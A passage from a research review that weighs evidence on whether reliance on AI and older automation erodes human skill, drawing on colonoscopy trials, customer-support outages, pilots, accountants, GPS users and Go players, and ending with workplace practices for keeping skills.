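The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. They seem to have kept about half of this gain without it, but much of what they kept reflects which doctors did the procedures. The three with the lowest detection rates before AI did 299 of the 678 procedures in the first phase and 56 of the 476 in the last. An analysis that adjusted for differences between doctors gave an odds ratio of 1.03 for the last phase compared with the first, so there was no clear sign that the AI had lastingly improved or worsened their detection. The analysis did not adjust for differences between patients, who were somewhat older in the last phase and had bowel inflammation less often. Doctors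 find more polyps in such patients, which could hide a small loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in timing may matter. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI makes people less attentive for as long as they expect its help, the effect might fade soon after they stop using it. An average over a hundred or more procedures could easily hide a bad first two weeks. The experienced Norwegians may also never have depended on the AI, since it didn't raise their detection and some of them found its sound signal disturbing.

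A Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023, so its doctors alternated between working with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors did. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the hospital introduced AI kept their higher rate in the rooms without it, and the weaker ones showed no clear change.

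Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. The two groups of patients may also have differed in ways the researchers' matching missed, since doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of patients without AI and 0.7 per cent of those with it. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group attribute this gap mainly to such unmeasured differences. They also say that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy have varied too much in length, doctors and methods to allow a definite conclusion.

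*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review of detection methods, also calls the evidence inconsistent. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) uses "signal" for a claim that rests on one study or on a design that, like a before-and-after comparison, leaves other explanations open. "Signal" is a fair description of the Polish finding. The finding gives clinics a reason to measure unaided detection regularly, but it is too weak to show that three months of AI makes experts a fifth worse.

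A better study would track clinics with and without AI at the same time. A study of US veterans' hospitals already does this. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that it covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 facilities with AI and 97 without, and that AI increased detection for doctors at every skill level. That increase was measured with the AI available, so it doesn't show whether the doctors' unaided detection had changed. The hospitals could find out by occasionally switching the AI off.

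### Customer-support agents during outages

The best workplace evidence that people can learn from an AI comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could send, edit or ignore. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

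The assistant occasionally failed, and agents had to answer customers alone. During these outages, they still finished chats faster than they had before they started using it. The advantage was larger for agents who had used the assistant for longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. If the assistant had only been a tool, their speed should have dropped back to its earlier level, and if they had come to depend on it, they might have been even slower.

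Following the suggestions closely may have helped agents learn because the developers had trained the assistant on past chats, with particular attention to how the company's best agents handled them. A new agent who sent a suggested reply had just read a good answer to a real question, and she might remember it the next time a customer couldn't log in. The suggestions worked like the solved problems that algebra pupils learn from. The researchers also found that weaker agents came to write more like the stronger ones.

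The outage data measure speed more than quality, and during a short outage an agent can still use phrases she saw an hour earlier. The outages may also have happened at unusual times. But the direction of the result is hard to explain if the assistant had mainly weakened the agents' skills.

Customer support differs from colonoscopy in two ways that probably matter. First, most of the gains in customer support went to agents who still had a lot to learn, whereas the Polish doctors had learned their job decades earlier and had little to gain from seeing another adenoma. Second, the AI gave a different kind of help. A suggested reply puts good practice into words that an agent can reuse, while a box on a screen shows where a growth is but not how to search the folds of the bowel. If the box appears before a doctor has spotted the growth, she doesn't find out whether she would have missed it.

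The Norwegian trial offers a rough way to separate these explanations, because its inexperienced doctors were novices using the perceptual kind of AI. They improved while it was on but kept no clear gain afterwards. This suggests that novices keep a gain only if the help contains something they can learn. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concluded that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later did better independent work than those who trained conventionally. The study looked back at only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

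A contract reviewer could be in either position, depending on what the AI shows. An AI that only highlights faulty clauses is like the box on the screen. One that also shows how the company's best lawyer would redraft each clause is closer to the support assistant, and a trainee might learn a good deal from it even when rushed.

### Cancer specialists over a year

Ehsan and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, studied how skilled people experience a decline in their own judgement, which detection rates and chat times don't measure. They followed cancer specialists who used AI decision support for a year. The AI made the specialists' work more efficient at first, but the researchers later identified what they call "intuition rust", a gradual dulling of expert judgement while results remained good.

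The researchers call this harm "asymptomatic" in its early stage, a term for diseases that do damage before the patient feels ill. A specialist whose first impression of a case has become less sharp may still produce the same treatment plan as before, because the AI supplies what she no longer notices. The researchers report that specialists eventually lost skill and feared they were becoming interchangeable.

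The study shows how such a decline could go unnoticed, and it covers a far longer period than any of the trials with an hour of practice. But it relied on the specialists' accounts and the researchers' interpretation, and didn't compare the specialists' unaided decisions with those of similar specialists who had no AI, so it doesn't measure how large the decline was. People who have begun to worry about their skill may also reinterpret ordinary doubts and mistakes as signs of decline.

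### When a chatbot disappears

Italy's data-protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, and the service was unavailable there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using records of more than 8,000 people from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet restrictions rose at the same time.

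Many programmers had probably found a way back to ChatGPT, so the recovery doesn't show that they had got used to working without it. The initial fall doesn't show that they had lost skill either, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months and some of the lost time may have gone into getting round the ban.

The result also changed when *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same researchers, extended the study to more than 36,000 people. In the larger sample, less experienced programmers in Italy produced slightly more and better code just after the ban, while experienced ones did less routine work. Perhaps beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which were frequent in early 2023. Both results come from the same event, so neither is a reliable basis for predicting how an outage would affect a company.

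Shorter outages mostly show how many people use a system. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that share trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors were using it to decide what to trade. But an investor who waits two hours for ChatGPT to return may still be able to read a company report herself. The customer-support study is more informative because it compared agents' work during outages with their work before they had AI.

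### Developers who avoid working alone

Some of the clearest evidence of unwillingness to work without AI came by accident, from an experiment measuring how much time AI saves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, pays software developers to list tasks they plan to do, then randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that this had stopped working properly because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Others declined to take part.

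METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which would put people off for reasons unrelated to AI. But the developers also chose which tasks to submit. A developer who expects a job to take two hours with AI and twenty without it has good reason to keep it out of an experiment that might make her do it without AI, even if she could do it perfectly well by herself. So the developers' behaviour is evidence of what they were willing to do, but only weak evidence of what they were able to do.

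The finding suggests that people skip the work that would keep them in practice. If a developer always saves the hard tasks for the AI, the skills those tasks require are the most likely to fade. But the finding isn't strong evidence that developers would refuse to work alone if they had to, because a broken payment system on a day when the AI is down is a stronger reason to do so than fifty dollars an hour and a contribution to research.

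The tasks that developers held back also make the measurement less reliable. Developers who had taken part in METR's earlier trial now seemed to take 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, since the missing tasks were often the ones where AI helped most. A long trial of deskilling would face a similar problem, because the people who most dislike working without AI, and who may have the most to lose, would be the least likely to join a trial that could require them to work without it.

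### What people say about their own dependence

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. These figures measure concern about the future. A physician may worry because she has noticed a change in herself, watched a junior colleague, or read about the Polish colonoscopies.

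Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI. They mostly meant that they used it constantly, used it to save effort and handed tasks over to it. Some people in the study also described weakening abilities and feelings of inadequacy. Yet the 74 people's scores on existing questionnaires for AI dependence did not indicate dependence.

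Many of those questionnaires borrow from research on addiction, so they measure signs such as preoccupation or emotional attachment. A student who can no longer start an essay without a chatbot may have neither. Milton and colleagues also found that people who called themselves dependent agreed more strongly than the others that they used chatbots to improve their abilities. They may have been right, or they may have mistaken better essays for an improvement in their own writing ability, and only a test without the chatbot could show which.

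Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada for a semester. The students worked in teams to design and build a web application, and the course encouraged them to use AI. In surveys and focus groups, some said they had let the AI make design decisions they didn't understand. They couldn't follow the resulting code, so when it broke they had to ask the AI to fix it, and then they understood even less. They reported shame, frustration and a loss of interest in their project.

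This is the feedback loop from the mathematical models as a student experiences it, except that the models don't include the shame. Other students in the same course kept their judgement or regained it, usually by learning the technologies that the AI was using. They said that relaxed deadlines and a class on working with AI had allowed them to do this. Cassee and colleagues had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether those students would have recovered anyway. None of this showed up in the surveys' tick-box questions, only in the answers students gave in their own words.

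### Dependence in real conversations

Studying records of what people type avoids relying on their own accounts. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used an AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude without researchers reading the individual chats. The main aim was to find conversations that might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

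The researchers treated dependency as one of several "amplifying factors", conditions that make such distortion more likely. They counted a person as dependent if she appeared to rely on the AI to get through everyday life, for example if she told it she couldn't manage her day without it. According to Anthropic's summary, severe dependency appeared in about one in 2,500 conversations, or roughly 600 in the whole sample.

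That is rare, but it is a rate per conversation, not per person. Suppose one user in a hundred were severely dependent and revealed it in one of every 25 conversations. If all users had the same number of conversations, the researchers would find severe dependence in only one conversation in 2,500.

The definition is also narrower than the kind of dependence that matters for skill. A contract reviewer who has forgotten how to read an indemnity clause will type something like "check clause 9", just as an expert in a hurry would, so no one could tell from the conversation what she could do alone. Sharma and colleagues deliberately separate deskilling from their main concern. In their view, losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining satellite navigation doesn't disempower anyone, and losing a skill matters only when the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on her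 own values.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that the researchers judged moderately or severely likely to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. This kind of self-report is therefore a poor guide to whether the help was good for the person.

### Why people misjudge their ability

Someone who always works with AI learns little about how well she would do without it. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development without performers' awareness?* (Macnamara et al., 2024) argues that AI may weaken experts' skills and slow learners' progress while keeping both from noticing. Before AI, a surgeon or analyst whose skill was slipping would have seen more mistakes, but AI may now prevent those mistakes and so remove the warning.

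Their article bases its prediction on earlier research on automation and skill, and does not prove it. Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related point in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* by having 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. A second study with 452 people gave similar results. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately.

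The participants judged how well they had done with the AI's help, so the experiment does not directly measure how people misjudge their unaided ability. But it gives reason to doubt self-reports of that ability, because people who can't tell how well they did on a test they just finished are unlikely to know how well they would have done without the AI.

Experienced professionals can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, 16 software developers used AI tools from early 2025 on projects they knew well. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with it. Those tools are now far out of date, but the developers misjudged their own working time, which they had every opportunity to notice.

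People can overestimate or underestimate how well they would work without AI. The 74 young adults who called themselves dependent might do better without a chatbot than they fear, and a reviewer who feels slow and clumsy on her first morning without AI may be comparing herself with it. So the survey of nurses and physicians can't show even roughly how much skill they have lost, and a survey in which nobody was worried wouldn't show that skills were intact. To find out what staff can do without AI, an employer has to watch them work without it. Self-reports are much better evidence of what people are willing to do, what they find distressing and when they began to hand work over.

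### What a workplace can show that a trial cannot

Unlike the short trials, the workplace evidence covers experienced people who had used AI for months with real patients and customers. It also includes behaviour that is relevant to dependence but that trials tend to suppress because it breaks their rules, such as Italian programmers evading a ban or developers saving their hardest tasks for the AI.

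Workplaces rarely provide a fair comparison. The Polish doctors' patients changed when the screening programme stopped, the Norwegian novices were gaining experience anyway, and the cancer specialists had no comparison group working without AI. Randomly assigning people to work with or without AI would deal with these differences. It would also let researchers vary the help the AI gives, whereas a hospital usually buys one system and uses it everywhere.

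Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in real clinics. Randomly choosing the days the AI is on, as the Polish centres did, measures how much the AI helps at the time. To measure how exposure to AI affects doctors' unaided detection, researchers would have to randomise which clinics get the AI first and test doctors without it at all the clinics in the same weeks. A company with forty contract reviewers could do this more easily. It could give the AI to twenty of them, chosen by lot, six months before the rest, and have all forty review the same few contracts without it every month. Colleagues might still share the AI's output, and some would be tempted to use other chatbots. But the company would learn whether its reviewers were losing skill. If it took the AI away for a few weeks at the end and kept testing them, it would also learn how long they took to recover.

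## Cases from older automation: pilots, accountants, navigators and Go players

Machines took over parts of skilled jobs long before AI assistants existed, so older automation can show how years of reliance affect people. Many airline pilots have spent most of their careers with computers that navigate for them. Drivers have used satellite navigation for about two decades, and programs have been able to beat professional Go players since 2016. These cases seldom include a fair comparison group, but they cover enough time for people to lose skills and sometimes regain them.

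### Why reliable machines leave people the hardest work

Engineers who automate a factory process often regard its human operator as slow and unreliable, so they hand as much of the job as they can to a computer. The operator does whatever the engineers could not work out how to automate, and must also take over when the computer fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that this removes the practice an operator needs to take over well. An operator who once controlled the process by hand but has since only watched it may have become a beginner again. Her corrections overshoot, and she can't easily tell whether the strange readings that result come from the fault or from her own clumsiness. She also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because something has usually gone wrong by the time she takes over.

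She also knows less about the current state of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who must take over within seconds has no time for that. A contract reviewer who takes over a half-finished negotiation from an AI has the same problem even if she is as skilled as ever, because she doesn't know which clauses the AI has already traded away.

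Asking people to watch the machine does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them log the readings doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond rescue. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Chatbots often don't, because their wrong answers can be as fluent as their right ones.

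Many people who monitored plants in 1983 had once controlled them by hand, and Bainbridge reported concern that later generations would lack the skills these operators relied on. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. Employers may have the least reason to pay for training on those systems, as in the model where investment in skill peaks at intermediate reliability.

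### What airline pilots kept and lost

Bainbridge argued from scattered studies and experience. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) directly tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, taking away different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along that route.

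The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. On the way to the airport with the autopilot off, they went significantly off course on only one of 96 assignments. They missed some assigned speeds, but not significantly more often than with the autopilot on. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing, when speed errors reached 12 in 32 assignments at one of the two levels of hand-flying. Only two of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the steering-guidance display off.

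The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. All of them had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 made at least one significant error.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
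| Stay above the published minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 |

The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, as the first two rows show. Their errors came from losing track of where they were and what should happen next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

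Casner and colleagues also disabled the cockpit's fault warnings without telling the pilots, and made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong but often did not work out what. When one altimeter gave false readings, five pilots did not compare it with the working ones, and all five strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 pilots trusted the readings until the warning of an approaching stall went off. Half of the pilots set it off between four and thirteen times. Those who had practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because airlines train for a few familiar faults.

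About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow the flight while the computer is flying, but lose them otherwise. That is plausible, but generally inattentive pilots would also daydream more and make more errors, even if automation had not affected their skills.

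Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using flight computers, so they may have already been making some of these errors. The copilot in the simulator followed orders but gave no advice, and a real one might have caught several mistakes. The contrast between the two kinds of skill is more convincing, because it appears within the same pilots and matches an older experiment. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that newly trained pilots who did not fly for four months kept most of their hand control but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight.

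Manual flying skill can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand and found that long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. The two groups may also differ in other ways, because airlines don't assign pilots to them at random. The result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation and would have missed a small loss of precision.

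Pilots may not notice that they have lost manual flying skill. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five.

Using automation is itself a skill that people can forget. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared eight pilots who were still flying with eight who had been away for six to twelve months and eight away for one to two years. Knowledge of how the flight computer and autopilot work and interact seemed to fade more than other knowledge. The ability to gather and combine information also seemed to fade more easily than the ability to plan or communicate. The groups were small, and the study measured time away from flying altogether, but it gives a reason to doubt that people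 who direct AI will keep that skill without practice.

Pilots can have a reason to avoid practising even when they are allowed to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some avoid flying by hand on normal flights because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. An employer who tracks every clause that contract reviewers miss could discourage them from working without AI in the same way.

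General-purpose AI mostly takes over the kind of work the pilots did badly, such as keeping track of a situation, choosing the next step and working out why something looks wrong. It can also make the plan, whereas the pilots still entered the route and could follow it on a chart. But a programmer or lawyer who loses access to AI can usually stop and look things up, which a pilot near the ground cannot do. Casner and colleagues warn that their results depend on people having mastered the skills before automation took over. Cash and colleagues list as an open question how far such early mastery protects a skill from AI.

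### An accounting firm that forgot part of its work

A group of accountants lost a skill so thoroughly that they overlooked part of their job, even though accountants have time to look things up. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Some of its accountants kept records of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machines, and calculated how much value the assets lost each year. The firm's country has different rules for company accounts and for tax, and if the resulting differences build up for several years, it is hard to trace where they began.

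In 2008 the firm bought software that did these calculations and produced reports laid out like the official tax form. The software worked very well, but the accountants' skills declined in several ways that nobody noticed at the time.

1. The tax office had often queried the accountants' reports. With the software, errors and queries became rare, so the accountants lost their main source of feedback.
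2. They stopped following the calculations. The software could explain how it had processed an asset, but they rarely used that function.
3. They stopped keeping up with tax law, because the supplier updated the software whenever the law changed. One accountant recalled tuning out during internal training.
4. They sent off reports without examining them. When the tax office did ask something, one accountant simply pasted in the answer that the software suggested.
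5. Managers saw faster work and no problems. They sent one expert user to outside courses, left attendance optional for everyone else, and did not test anyone's knowledge.

In 2015 the managers replaced the software with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's IT. They did not realise how much the old software did, and the new system had no functions for fixed assets. The expert user was unhappy with the decision and soon left.

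Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had allocated the differences between the accounting and tax figures, because the old software had done it automatically and the accountants hadn't known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the software vendor. The accountants didn't know what to ask for, unlike a reviewer who knows she is bad at spotting faulty liability caps and can ask a colleague to check them.

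The loss involved both deskilling and never-skilling. One accountant with extensive experience of fixed assets became unsure how to do the work. Two others who had joined at about the time the software arrived never learned the difficult cases well.

To recover, the accountants studied old client records in an offline copy of the software and used spreadsheets to work out what it had done. They read its manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and wrote instructions for future use. The firm ran workshops on example cases and made outside training compulsory. The accountants were still struggling in late 2016, but by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

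The accountants had therefore still not fully recovered after well over a year, whereas skills adapt over about five weeks under Lambiotte's illustrative timing. The firm is not a clean measure of relearning time, because the accountants had clients to serve and had lost the colleague who used to train them, and some were learning parts of the work for the first time. But an employer who expects to lose an AI would be unwise to assume that her staff will recover in a few weeks.

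Rinta-Kahila and colleagues compare the software to caffeine for someone who sleeps badly. Caffeine relieves the symptom, which reduces the pressure to deal with the cause, and the person then needs more of it. At the firm, the software made a difficult task easier, good results made staff and managers complacent, and the task became harder for anyone who had to do it without help.

The evidence comes from 25 interviews, largely with the firm's staff, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. Some of their difficulty also came from the extra work of using a spreadsheet, which would slow even a fully skilled accountant. But the unallocated differences were real errors that outsiders noticed, so the evidence isn't only how people felt. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) described the same case earlier, so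 the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

The accountants' case resembles office work with AI more closely than flying does, but their software followed fixed rules and almost never made mistakes. An AI that sometimes gets a tax rule wrong would give accountants more reason to keep checking, at least while they could still recognise an error. They could also ask a general-purpose AI to teach them the rules they had forgotten, which might help them recover their skills much faster. But they might instead ask it to do the work, and come to depend on it as they had on the older software.

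### Satellite navigation and the return of the sextant

Drivers who follow GPS directions skip most of the reasoning involved in finding a route. In a 2020 study of habitual GPS use, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers in virtual environments. Those who had used GPS more over their lives did worse when they had to find their own way. This might be because people with a poor sense of direction rely on GPS more, but the heavier users did not report using it for that reason.

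Dahmani and Bohbot tested 13 of the drivers again three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. This is better evidence than a single comparison because it follows the same people, but 13 is a very small sample, and the drivers chose how much to use GPS. A driver whose memory was already declining might have used it more for that reason. Lambiotte cites research that found a similar association among expert drivers.

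If the decline is real, it may also weaken the argument that AI threatens particular skills more than basic mental abilities, because spatial memory seems closer to a basic ability than contract review does. But the tests may have measured a habit of noticing landmarks and building a mental map, which people could recover with practice.

In 1998, the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, the practice of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. It began teaching the subject again in the 2015–16 academic year because an enemy might disrupt or hack GPS.

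A star sight taken with a sextant is much less accurate than GPS and requires a clear enough sky, but it doesn't depend on satellites, and the Navy only needs officers to find their position well enough to carry on. A long loss of GPS may be unlikely, but it could be disastrous for a warship, and an attack could affect every ship in an area at once, so they could not all rely on one another for help. By the earlier calculation of when a skill is worth keeping, this is a strong case for paying for some lessons even if most officers never need them.

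The Navy could also restart the lessons fairly easily because the skill had survived elsewhere. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its graduates needed it to pass their licensing exam. Textbooks and tables still existed too. The accounting firm had less to draw on. Its department head still knew the work well, but most of the accountants had forgotten it or never fully learned it, and the expert user who trained them had left.

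Celestial navigation is a well-defined method with one purpose. A law firm or hospital that uses general-purpose AI for many kinds of work has no single equivalent skill, and would have to decide which of its skills to preserve. The Navy's decision shows that an institution can restore a skill it has dropped, but we can't tell from lessons alone how well its officers could navigate after weeks without GPS.

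### Go and chess players who improved

Go professionals have had programs far stronger than themselves for about ten years, and their play has improved. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and strong programs soon became publicly available. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice.

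Professional Go players' moves improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also departed from familiar sequences more often, and these new moves became better on average. Players can't consult a program during professional games, so the improvement is in their unaided play.

The study compares players before and after the programs arrived, so other changes in training may have contributed. Players may also have memorised some of the openings that the programs often play. A move that is new in human games can still be copied from a program, so the rise in new moves doesn't show how much the players understood. But players can use even memorised openings without a program, and nothing in the results suggests that the first five years or so of studying with stronger machines made professionals worse.

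In *Training with AI* (2023), Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka studied an earlier case, the spread of chess computers, which reached different players at different times. Players improved when they could train with a computer, apparently because it replaced scarce human training partners. But the computers did not make typical human mistakes, so players who trained with them did not learn to exploit those mistakes. A trainee negotiator who practised only with an AI might similarly be unprepared for an opponent who is tired or angry.

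The players may have improved because they train with the program but have to play matches alone, so they regularly use their skill without help, and their income or reputation depends on it. The accountants, by contrast, always had their software until the firm removed it.

Feedback in Go is also fast. A program can show a player within seconds how much a move reduced her chance of winning, and she can try another move to see what would have followed. A contract reviewer may wait ten years to learn whether a clause causes harm. An AI could assess the clause quickly, but its assessment is less trustworthy than the estimate of a Go program that reliably beats every human player.

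Players also try to understand why the program recommends a move. Go programs generally don't give reasons in words, so a player has to work out the reason herself by following the suggested sequences and testing alternatives. General-purpose AI can offer an explanation immediately. That could save a learner hours of confusion, but the explanation may be wrong, and she could miss the work that would have taught her to judge the next case.

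The accountants' software also offered explanations, but the accountants hardly ever opened them. They had little reason to, since the report would use the software's calculations either way. A Go player has more reason to study the analysis, because she may lose her next game if she skips it. A firm could give its contract reviewers a similar reason to study the AI's work by regularly having them review contracts alone, with results that count, and then comparing their findings with the AI's.

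## Practices that keep people able to work without the system

One way to keep contract reviewers able to work without AI is to have them do so occasionally, with results that count. A company can also change how the AI shows its answers, or plan for losing its AI vendor. Researchers have tested very little of this on professionals over months or years. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish colonoscopy study, says in Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Sánchez searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found only one study, so there has been little chance to test a remedy.

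Some employers are acting anyway. In a Boston Consulting Group survey that Singh and colleagues cite, about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, though executives may be no better than surgeons at judging it. For now, employers have to rely on advice from aviation, research about forgetting, and experiments that last about an hour.

### Choosing which skills to keep

Practice takes time, so a team has to let some skills go. It can roughly decide which to keep by asking how much harm would follow if nobody could do the task, when people would have to do it themselves, how long they would take to relearn it, and who else could do it. Comparing each skill's yearly value with the cost of keeping it would require probabilities and dollar figures that most teams don't have. The table applies the four questions to invented examples of contract work.

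| Skill | Harm if nobody can do it | When people would need it | Relearning time | Who else has it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a faulty liability cap | A lawsuit | In an outage of more than two days | Two weeks | Colleagues who use the same AI | Everyone keeps it |
| Noticing that a lease is unusual | The AI's errors go out unseen | Every week, with the AI running | Months | Nobody | Everyone keeps it |
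| Reviewing a ship charter | Large, but the work is rare | In an outage of more than a month | A year | A specialist law firm | Two people keep it |
| Drafting a routine notice | A short delay | In any outage | A day | Anyone with a template | Let it go |

Contracts with liability caps have to go out within two days, so the reviewer can't take two weeks to relearn how to handle the caps. The reviewer needs to notice unusual leases even if the AI never fails, so that skill is worth keeping however reliable the vendor is. Colleagues can serve as a backup only if they also practise without the AI.

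Before dropping a skill, the team should also ask what else people learn by practicing it. A trainee who drafts fifty routine notices learns how notice periods work, and she may later need that knowledge to spot a bad renewal clause. Drafting notices might therefore be worth keeping for trainees but not for anyone else.

Aviation regulators have already made choices like these. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ranks "aircraft upset", in which an aircraft pitches, banks or loses energy in a way the crew didn't intend, as the highest-risk area for airlines. According to EASA's *Conversation Aviation* (2026), upsets are rare but leave little margin for recovery, and weak manual flying contributes to them. Pilots have no time to relearn anything during an upset, so recovering from one is an obvious skill to keep.

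In the United States, airlines must train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including recovering from a stall, taking off with a failed engine and flying without reliable airspeed readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists these manoeuvres in its guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022). It also wants airlines to break each one down into the tasks, knowledge and skills it requires. A contract team could break down its reviews in the same way. To find a faulty liability cap, a reviewer has to know what a normal cap looks like, find the definitions that change the cap's meaning and check it against the insurance clause. She might still recognise a normal cap after she has stopped checking caps against the insurance clause.

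### Arranging the daily work

Singh and colleagues list several ways institutions keep people involved. Some ban AI in certain settings or give people access in stages. Some require people to complete a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access, and others have people commit to a judgement before they consult the AI. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

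Reaching your own answer before seeing the AI's is slow. In an eight-hour day, the contract reviewer finishes six contracts alone, at 80 minutes each, and twenty with the AI, at 24 minutes each. If she reads one contract a day before opening the AI's list, she finishes between 17 and 18. If she reads every contract first, she finishes only six. Her company could accept the first arrangement but probably not the second, and it could pick the daily contract from the kinds the AI handles worst.

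Reading a contract before seeing the AI's list of faulty clauses need not lower the quality of a reviewer's work, because she can still accept the AI's verdict afterwards wherever it has the better record. It also gives the company a running record of what she finds alone. But she has to make a real attempt. If the tool unlocks its list when she clicks a button marked "I have read this contract", she will soon click it without reading. A better tool would ask her to mark the clauses she thinks are faulty. The evidence for committing first is still indirect, because the main trials did not include a group of AI users who had to try before asking for help.

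A company can also keep trainees away from the AI until they can do the work. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people with little skill become dependent after delegating only a small share of their tasks, which is a reason to delay beginners' access. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines a real barrier of this kind in competitive programming, where contestants must pass qualifying rounds that ban AI to reach the elite contests. Among newer contestants who got through, those whose practice had shifted further towards an AI style did better without AI.

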